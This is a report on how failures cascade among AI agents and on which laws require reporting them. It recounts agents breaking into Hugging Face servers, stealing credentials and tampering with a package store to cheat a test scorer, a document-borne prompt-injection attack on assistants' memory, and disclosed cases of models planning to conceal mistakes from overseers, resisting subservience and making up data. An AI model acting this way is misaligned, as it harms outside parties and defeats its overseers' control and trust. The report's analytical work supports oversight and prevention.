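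According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. They took credentials and some private data, including a large file from a user's account. They went from a single server to administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had linked the attack to OpenAI, says that the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and found no sign of tampering with public models or published software.

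The realised severity was therefore limited, but the potential severity was higher because other organisations download models and code from Hugging Face. Agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed merging the change, but it never reached a release.

The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Both accounts describe cheating on a test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

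The percentages are rough because Wijk and colleagues had six days and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to classify most of the material. They warn that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

A mistake spread among the agents along with the techniques. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the answers that the scorer checked for, but they expected it to check their transcripts too and disqualify them for cheating. The investigators understand that OpenAI's scorer didn't do this. If so, hundreds of agents attacked a company to get past a check that didn't exist, and none of them corrected the error.

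Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents in training runs were already leaving one another notes in the same package store. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the communication between agents. Each of these events did little damage, but each was a precursor, because the later agents repeated the same steps and went further.

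### Five ways for a failure to travel

A *cascade* is a chain in which one failure causes further failures in other systems or agents. The most obvious way for a failure to spread is through a message, and people who run agents may not know that messages can pass between them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. With one widely available tool, two supposedly separate runs shared a network by default, and the researchers passed three new pieces of text from one to the other. The same kind of transfer failed with a different tool that gave each run its own network. The researchers supplied the address of the other run themselves, so the experiment does not show that an agent would find it.

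Messages can also carry a failure through a system that is working as designed. Many developers use an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a poor decision by the orchestrator affects every agent below it, because those agents usually can't see the whole task and so are unlikely to notice the mistake.

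Shared memory and credentials let a failure outlast the agent that caused it. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them where every later agent could use them. On 19 July, after the first group of agents had been switched off, agents running a different model found key material that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access.

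A failure can spread through a software supply chain to everyone who installs the affected component. From 9 July, agents at OpenAI replaced a trusted piece of test software in the package store with their own version. Any test machine that loaded it would have run the agents' code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. As with the refused pull request, the potential severity of this near miss depends on how many machines would have loaded the software.

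Systems can also harm people by reacting to one another, even when none of them malfunctions. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) gives the example of pricing algorithms in the German fuel market, which pushed prices up by responding to each other's prices. The paper criticises draft EU reporting guidance for assuming that a single system causes an incident. An investigator who examined each fuel-pricing algorithm separately might find nothing wrong.

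Finally, copies of one model can fail in the same way without communicating. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran the same internal OpenAI model, and many had been given the same kind of impossible task. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

After an incident, it is often hard to tell whether agents copied a behavior from each other or arrived at it separately through a common cause. One agent on the board created a personal mailbox on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. The investigators found no clear case of one agent copying the practice from another until later. The distinction matters for prevention because separating the agents would stop the copying, but a thousand isolated copies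 of one agent could still make the same mistake on the same day.

### Experiments on spreading errors and attacks

Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios to test whether agents continue harmful work that others have begun. In each, they gave an agent a record of unsafe work in progress, in which a prohibited action was about to happen, and told it to continue. They generated these records with a model they had modified to behave badly.

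In tests of four model set-ups, agents carried out a prohibited action 0 to 5% of the time on normal tasks and 40 to 95% of the time after inheriting the unsafe work. The rate after inheriting the work was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone simply asked for the same harmful result. An agent that rarely takes prohibited actions on normal tasks may still be quite likely to continue unsafe work it inherits.

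The low figures are less reassuring than they seem because they come from only 20 scenarios. An agent that behaves safely in all 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Wu and colleagues also measured one handover at a time, so they did not show a failure spreading from agent to agent by itself.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated a deliberate attack and followed it as documents passed from person to person many times. The simulated people worked in groups, and each had a private AI assistant with a memory. The assistants could not contact each other, but their users exchanged reports and other documents in their ordinary work. The attacker hid instructions in one document. If an assistant remembered the instructions and included them in something it wrote later, the next person's assistant could pick them up.

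In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60 to 80% of the assistants and travelled through up to eight handovers. These figures show what a determined attacker could achieve, because the researchers refined the instructions over many attempts before testing them on new groups. The main version also relied on an outside service that put a clean copy of the instructions into each new document. When assistants had to reproduce the instructions from memory, they summarised or dropped parts of them, and the attack weakened with each step.

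Accidental errors are more common than attacks. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured whether individual agents pass on, worsen or correct a mistaken input, and used the results to predict which systems would let errors reach the final answer. Across three base models, six ways of organising the agents and ten knowledge and reasoning settings, the predicted and measured rankings had a mean correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. A developer could use this approach to find weak points without waiting for a large failure. However, a ranking does not show how bad any of the systems is.

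### The arithmetic of a cascade

A *branching process* is a simple mathematical model of a cascade. One failure causes some number of further failures, each of those causes more, and so on. The *propagation rate*, r, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If r is 0.5, the first failure causes half a failure on average, those cause a quarter, and the expected total is:

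1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The formula holds only when r is below 1. The mean total is 2 failures when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9, and 100 when r is 0.99. A small reduction in r, from 0.99 to 0.9, therefore makes the average cascade ten times smaller.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies the formula to agents that create other agents. The result depends on how many of the new agents receive the authority to do something risky. If each authorised agent creates ten others and 9% of them receive authority, r is 0.9 and the mean total is ten authorised agents. At 9.9%, the mean total is 100, and at 10% it is infinite.

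When r is above 1, a cascade can grow indefinitely, but it doesn't have to. The first failure may happen to cause no others. Suppose the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent events. The chance q that a cascade dies out by itself is then the smallest solution of:

q = e^(−r(1 − q))

When r is 1.5, q is about 0.42, so about 42% of cascades that start with one failure die out without intervention.

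| r | Cascades that die out by themselves | Mean size of those that die out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 100 |
| 1.1 | 82% | about 11 |
| 1.5 | 42% | about 2.7 |

The last row shows that a small cascade is not evidence of a safe system. At an r of 1.5, the cascades that die out contain fewer than three failures on average, which is below the average at an r of 0.9. Their sizes have exactly the same distribution as those of cascades in a system with an r of about 0.63. An organisation that had seen only one or two small cascades could not tell whether its system was safe or explosive.

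Observing more cascades would give better evidence about r. If r were 1.5, five cascades in a row would all die out only about 1% of the time, but if r were 1.1, they would do so 38% of the time. Large systems are also more dangerous because cascades can start in more places. If r is 1.5 and five separate failures each start a cascade, the chance that at least one takes off is about 99%. OpenAI's tests had many possible starting points, since tens of thousands of agents were running and many were stuck on impossible tasks.

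Cascade size also varies widely when r is just below 1. At r = 0.99, the mean size is 100 failures, but just over half of all cascades stop after one or two.

The Poisson assumption is too simple, because some agents have far more influence than others. If one failure in ten causes 15 more and the other nine cause none, the propagation rate is still 1.5, but about 94% of cascades die out and the rest grow very quickly. The Hugging Face agents had coordinators with this kind of influence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they chose at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

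### Estimating the propagation rate

The electrical engineer Ian Dobson used branching processes to study blackouts, in which the failure of one power line can overload others. Large blackouts are rare, but utilities keep records of many small outages. Dobson grouped outages that happened close together into cascades, and used their timing to divide each cascade into generations. The simplest estimate of r is the number of failures that followed from others, divided by the number that could have caused them.

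Suppose a company's logs contain 40 finished cascades with 100 failures in total. Forty of those were the first in their cascade, so the other 60 must have followed from earlier ones:

r ≈ (100 − 40) / 100 = 0.6

With this much data, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.75. The company could now use small events to estimate how often a large cascade would occur, without having seen one. The road-safety researchers similarly estimated crashes from close encounters.

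The accuracy of the estimate depends on which cascades it includes. If the company's r were really 1.5 but its database held only the cascades that had died out, the same calculation would give about 0.63. Cutting off the records early causes a similar problem. *EVOMAL* (2026), which models the spread of poisoned skills that coding agents save and reuse, acknowledges that five rounds may be too few to show whether the spread is dying out or taking over. An analyst should therefore count a failure as a possible cause only if the logs cover enough time afterwards to show what it led to.

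Common causes also distort the result. If a faulty update makes 50 agents fail in the same minute, a program that groups failures by time will record one original failure and 49 that it caused. It will put r at 0.98 even though no agent has affected any other. Separating the agents would not help, because the next faulty update would still reach them all.

Agents and the people who run them also change their behaviour as a cascade develops, so r doesn't stay constant. The jump in participation on 11 July came after one agent showed that a technique worked. An estimate based on the previous day would not have predicted it. An operator who notices the problem and cuts a connection can also lower r.

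Real populations are also finite. As more agents fail, fewer remain that could fail next, and r falls. If every agent is equally likely to affect every other, a cascade that takes off with an initial r will eventually reach a share z of the population, where:

z = 1 − e^(−rz)

An initial r of 1.5 gives a final share of 58%, and an initial r of 2 gives 80%. The 60 to 80% in *Share-Borne AI Virus* would correspond only loosely to an r between 1.5 and 2, because those assistants received documents along fixed lines of work instead of mixing at random.

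A single large cascade in a finite population provides little information about r. Every failure except the first is caused by an earlier one, so each failure causes an average of just under 1 other over the whole cascade. For the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board, the average would be 1,199/1,200 however quickly the board had grown. An analyst would have to calculate r separately for the first few generations. Even that would be difficult here, because agents usually found the board by browsing and read messages from many others, so no single agent had brought them in. OpenAI also launched more groups of agents on 10 and 11 July, which kept adding potential members.

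The board also did not show how large the cascade would have become. The investigators think an outside process probably killed the agents that stopped on 12 July. Until then, the attack was not dying out or running short of participants.

Finally, r counts failures without measuring how severe they are. One agent posting a password that opens a hospital's records could do more harm than a thousand agents repeating a harmless error. Most of the 70,000 messages would also look trivial if someone rated them one at a time, which is an argument for *clustering*, or assessing related small events together as one larger event.

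### Speed and recovery in the Flash Crash

The propagation rate, r, doesn't measure how quickly failures spread. At an r of 1.5, the twelfth generation of a growing cascade contains about 130 new failures on average. People have almost two weeks to intervene before then if each generation takes a day, but only an hour if each takes five minutes.

An incident can spread among automated systems very quickly. On 6 May 2010, automated trading systems in the United States reacted to each other's sales, and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes, as Fernández Ashman and colleagues recount. These were conventional programs, not language models, and many were doing what their owners had designed them to do. Selling when prices fall can be a sensible rule for one trader, but when many traders follow it, each sale sets off more.

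The recovery was nearly as fast. An automatic safeguard in Chicago paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to rise soon afterwards. Most shares regained most of their losses within about half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Judged by end-of-day prices, the crash would look much less serious than it did at its lowest point.

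This was possible because the market had a central place to stop trading, an automatic trigger that didn't wait for a person, and losses that officials could partly reverse. The Hugging Face attack had none of these features. The agents worked across several companies' systems, and OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but nobody can take back data that someone else has copied. Two cascades with the same r and speed can therefore differ greatly in potential severity, depending on whether anyone can stop them and undo the results.

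### Can agents contain each other's failures?

Agents can check one another, so adding agents doesn't necessarily make a system more fragile. If a reviewer catches a share d of the errors that would otherwise spread, the propagation rate falls from r to r(1 − d). A reviewer that catches just over a third of them would bring an r of 1.5 below the threshold of 1. Near that threshold, even mediocre checking can be very valuable. If r is 0.99, catching half the errors would cut the average cascade from 100 failures to about two.

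Some experiments support this. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups coped better with faulty members when agents challenged one another's work or an inspector read their messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) divides a group's error rate by that of a single agent, so a result below 1 means working together reduces errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites error-amplification factors of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. Amplification was about three-quarters lower with coordination, but the group still made more errors than one agent.

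An error rate can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 17.2 is possible only if the single agent fails less than 6% of the time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* defines a second factor that is easy to confuse with this one, but it measures extra computing work instead of wrong answers.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* models a group that fails if any member's error goes uncaught. If ten agents each fail 2% of the time on their own part of a task, the group fails about 18% of the time. A coordinator that catches 80% of errors reduces this to about 4%. These rates should be compared with the failure rate of a single agent doing all ten parts, not with the 2% rate for one part. At the same error rate per part, the single agent would also fail about 18% of the time, so dividing up the work does no damage in itself, and the coordinator helps a great deal.

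The agents on OpenAI's message board checked each other. When one of them crashed during a risky experiment, others quickly warned everyone not to repeat it. When another asked whether it should email a researcher to request access to private data, a second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had asked complied. Wijk and colleagues also found one agent that recognised the Hugging Face attack as malicious and refused to take part.

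However, these checks mostly protected the agents' own project. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. Reviewers reduce r only for failures that they recognise and have some reason to stop, so copies of the same model working towards the same goal are poorly suited to reviewing each other.

Noticing an error isn't enough either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found that an error typically passed through five recorded steps before its effects became visible. In 90% of one system's failed runs, there was evidence that contradicted the error, but the system didn't use it. The same system detected a problem in 41% of its failures but didn't respond effectively. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often checking succeeds. The staff who saw the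 alert on 27 June similarly noticed a problem but let the run continue.

Better-designed barriers may contain most cascades. OpenAI reports that agents in its tests were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software its customers use. It also found that an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These results are preliminary, OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards, and the attack happened in a research setting without those safeguards.

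Most cascades among AI agents plausibly stop early, since nearly all documented incidents stayed small. This does not show that r is safely below 1, because the branching model also predicts many small cascades when r is above 1. To tell the two cases apart, investigators would need records of both small and large cascades that show which agent affected which, and few organisations have any reason to keep such records.

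## Which AI events do current laws, standards and databases count?

A legal duty to report serious events would give organisations a reason to keep such records. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States impose this duty, but mostly for harm that has already happened. The test in US government guidance from October 2026 and in a disclosure scheme at OpenAI is instead whether an AI system went beyond its limits. An event like the refused pull request meets that test, but would almost never have to be reported under the laws.

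### The EU's serious incident

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has no general definition of an incident. Article 3(49) defines a *serious incident*, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote it in full. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
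- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Sidhu and colleagues read this definition as covering realised harm but not near misses. The word "indirectly" allows for intermediate steps between the AI's error and the harm, so a wrong AI diagnosis could count if a doctor acted on it and the patient died. But someone still has to die or suffer serious harm. If a pharmacist caught the mistake in time, it would not count as a serious incident, even if the same fault could have killed many patients.

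The item on fundamental rights treats the breach of the law itself as the harm. A company that unlawfully exposes personal data may have breached an obligation protecting these rights even if nobody misuses the data. The item could therefore cover some events that do little visible damage.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, law enforcement or running critical infrastructure, and those that act as safety components in regulated products. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

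According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm that summarised the European Commission's draft guidance, the reporting period starts once the provider has established that its system caused the event, or that it is reasonably likely to have done so. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It therefore can't wait until it is certain that its system caused the harm, but there must still be a harm to report.

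Article 73 also has an exception for providers that already report under equivalent EU rules, such as makers of medical devices. It only requires them to report infringements of fundamental rights.

Whatever its formal starting date, Article 73 will have almost nothing to apply to until December 2027, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules that make a system high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

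Article 55 matters more for the events of summer 2026. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and has applied since 2 August 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes its requirement that providers report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules on these models.

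It is unclear how far Article 55 applies inside a developer's own laboratory. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A closed test in which an agent gets out onto the live internet doesn't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI and Anthropic effectively ran real-world tests without meaning to.

### Near misses in the EU code of practice

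The Commission has also endorsed a voluntary code of practice that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI signed it in 2025. Hennis (2026), who writes for a company that sells compliance training, points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that near misses appear three times in the code but nowhere in the AI Act.

Under Measure 1.3, a developer must reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Such events can also be grounds for updating the report on a particular model under Measure 7.6, and Measure 2.1 includes information about them in the process for identifying risks. A signatory therefore has to take near misses into account in its own work, but it doesn't have to report each one to the AI Office.

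The code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Article 3(49) has no separate category for such breaches, and a voluntary code can't add one to the law. But the five-day deadline suggests that the code's drafters expected some breaches to count as serious incidents, presumably because they seriously harm property or infringe people's rights.

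OpenAI has reported an event that may not have met the legal definition of a serious incident. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. On 7 September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the takeover, but did not say when it received the report or which article the report came under. Hennis argues that the case is hard to fit into the definition in Article 3(49). Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account indicates a breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property.

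The code makes it easier for a company to report out of caution, because signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI also had a reputation to repair by the time it filed, since outsiders had already revealed the episode. Its report shows that a developer can report more than the law clearly requires, but not that the law covers such events.

The case for reporting the Hugging Face attack was stronger. OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable under the Act, although similar future incidents may not be. Because the agents had taken private data and credentials, serious harm to property or an infringement of data protection law is at least plausible. Either would be much less plausible if Hugging Face had blocked the agents an hour earlier, even though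 they would have been just as dangerous.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds:

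- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

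*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from publicly available information, lawful federal activity, and combinations of software in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

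Only the rule on deception is a *pre-harm trigger*, meaning a rule that requires reporting or action when a specified event occurs, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. It exempts evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour. Everything else on the list requires harm, so if a hostile government stole a powerful model's weights, that wouldn't be a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. Some summaries list "theft of model weights" or "loss of control" as reportable without mentioning this condition, which makes the law sound much broader than it is.

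A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such a risk does not make an event reportable if it doesn't already qualify as a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act has the same four categories. The legislature's original version set the threshold at death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, but the state replaced it in 2026 with a definition taken from California. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it.

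New York's reporting deadline is much tighter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section of the law on incident reports, gives a developer 72 hours after it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state and does not count falls in share prices as property damage. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for each later violation.

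| Rule | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Yes | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | Yes | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Yes for reports, no for internal risk reviews | 2 to 15 days | 2025, for companies that sign |
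| California SB 53 | Yes, unless the model deceived its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, unless the model deceived its developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | January 2027 |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the Hugging Face attack against the definition that California and New York share with a law in Illinois. Nobody was injured and the losses were far below $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could apply. They considered its conditions in turn:

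1. Had the agents deceived OpenAI? They might simply have used every available means to finish the task, and it wasn't yet public whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. Did the attack fall outside an evaluation designed to elicit it? Arguably yes, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
3. Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk? This was the hardest condition to meet, because a limited break-in is a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

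Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The independent investigation published in August makes it easier to argue that there was deception, because it found that the agents were mainly trying to trick the automated scorer into passing them. A lawyer for OpenAI could still reply that a test scorer isn't one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The investigation did less to settle whether the attack showed a greater risk of catastrophe, and all the conditions must be met.

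They also object that the rule requires answers too early. A developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about catastrophic risk, until someone has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. New York's "reasonable belief" standard helps a little, but a developer would still need a reasonable belief about each condition.

California and New York both collect some information about harm that hasn't occurred. Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. An official could learn from a summary that a model was dangerous without hearing about a specific near miss. The summaries and the incident reports are confidential. The public will get only anonymised annual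 figures, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

### A test based on control

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Their document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that this is the Trump administration's term for AI.

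The National Law Review (2026) defines two new terms. In an *SI control incident*, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must exist to define the task or ensure human oversight. An *SI control near-miss* is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

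Neither definition mentions damage, so a control near miss is an event that almost led to a loss of control, whereas a near miss in the usual sense almost caused harm. The refused pull request was a near miss in the usual sense, but it would probably be a full control incident, because the agent had already left the simulation and acted against a real project. If an agent searched for a way out of the simulation and found one, but ran out of time before using it, that would be a control near miss.

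The pull request isn't a completely clear case, because AISI had given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. The word "implicit" makes it clearer, since few people would think that permission to use the internet includes permission to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code.

The agencies' examples of control incidents include contacting outside parties or making payments without authorisation, operating physical equipment in unauthorised ways, and exploiting a weakness that a person created by mistake. The last example means that a laboratory can't dismiss an event just because its own staff's mistake made it possible.

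According to The Vanguard USA, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't a control incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by the co-founder of a security company, calls this a blind spot. A hospital that loses its records would hardly care whether the agent had acted on its own initiative. The distinction still helps in finding the cause, because a developer would fix a hijacked agent differently from one that exceeded its task unprompted. Existing cybersecurity rules also cover many of the attacks that the definition leaves out.

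The practices recommend that organisations set up severity scoring before anything goes wrong. Scoring matters when a definition has no minimum level of harm, because an agent that reads one file outside its folder and an agent that takes over a company's servers could both be control incidents. The word "significant" excludes the most trivial cases, but organisations would still rely heavily on the score to separate minor incidents from serious ones.

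The agencies ask organisations to meet their existing legal reporting duties first, then to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should describe and explain the unsanctioned actions, not just list the compromised systems. Organisations should also notify everyone whose systems an agent exploited, even if only to reach another target, and tell the public as early as feasible.

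All of these practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for reasonable care, which could give them some force in contracts and lawsuits. NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that the new edition may have one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

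### What developers choose to disclose

OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour in September 2026, along with six reports. By *misaligned* it means that a model pursued objectives nobody intended. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes the cases:

- During training, an unreleased version of the Astra model left notes telling itself not to be subservient to humans. This happened 27 times.
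- GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes about concealing mistakes and misaligned behaviour from the people overseeing it. OpenAI says this happened "many" times.
- A model used exposed credentials without permission while looking for earnings figures for a California county, failed to find them, and made up the data.
- A model that had solved a problem without using the web uploaded a file so that it could cite a web source.
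- Agents used an internal software store as a message board.
- Agents that were supposed to use only local files uploaded them to public websites to share them.

None of these did damage on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, and most would probably score very low on any measure of realised harm. OpenAI disclosed them because of what the models had done, so the framework is closer to the agencies' definition of a control incident than to the EU's definition of a serious incident.

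The notes about concealment also come closest, of everything on the list, to what California's rule on deception covers, because the model hid things from its own developer outside any test designed to make it do so. It is debatable whether that demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", since an observer could see it either as the kind of early warning the rule exists to capture or as a model trying to avoid a bad mark.

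The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish. Readers therefore can't infer from the six reports how often such behaviour occurs, or tell which cases OpenAI considered and left out. OpenAI notes that no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for these disclosures, and says it hopes to develop one with other developers and governments.

The TechRadar column counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. Its author's own tally is more than 80, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Both figures are one person's counts, and the gap between them illustrates how much the total depends on the definition used.

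SB 53 comes closest to a common requirement. Every large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The law doesn't set a lower threshold for these frameworks than for official reports, so a developer could comply without promising to tell anyone about near misses.

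### What public databases count

Databases can record an event even if nobody had a duty to report it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository both include events that only potentially cause harm, but the repository requires them to have become public.

Some of these collections also classify harms. A framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology distinguishes harms that have occurred from those that may yet occur, and tangible harm, which must involve an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. The AI Incident Database hosts this framework and several others, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so a search for potential harm would miss many relevant events.

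The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents by cause and by type of harm. The causal labels record whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional and when it occurred. The harm labels cover seven domains and 24 subdomains. The tracker also rates the severity of each incident and labels the ratings direct, indirect or inferred. These labels are worth keeping with the ratings, because an average that combines them would mix observed damage with someone's conclusions about it.

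Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several ways to classify events can be useful because each answers a different question, but that conflicting legal definitions cause problems because those definitions determine who has to do what. They also note that AI, unlike more mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

### Two events under the same rules

Two cases from 2026 show how much the classification of the same facts depends on the definition used. In an Anthropic cyber test, an agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security vendor. According to TechRadar, the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic's evaluation partner, although the models had been told they were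 in an offline simulation.

In the other case, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified the Australian authorities 84 days after the breach.

| Rule or definition | Malicious package | Medicare files | Did it require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A test agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system | Same | No |
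| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious harm to property is doubtful, and the testing exemption may apply | Files held in Australia are unlikely to involve EU rights law, and the testing exemption may apply | Uncertain, but probably not |
| California SB 53 | No reported injury, and the agent deceived outsiders, not Anthropic | No reported injury or deception of OpenAI | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | No, because it applies from 2027 |
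| US agencies' control incident | Probably fits | Probably fits, if nobody told the agent to enter | No, because it is voluntary and came later |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework | Covers only OpenAI | Probably fits | No, because it is voluntary |
| AI Incident Database | Fits as harm or near harm | Fits as harm or near harm | No |

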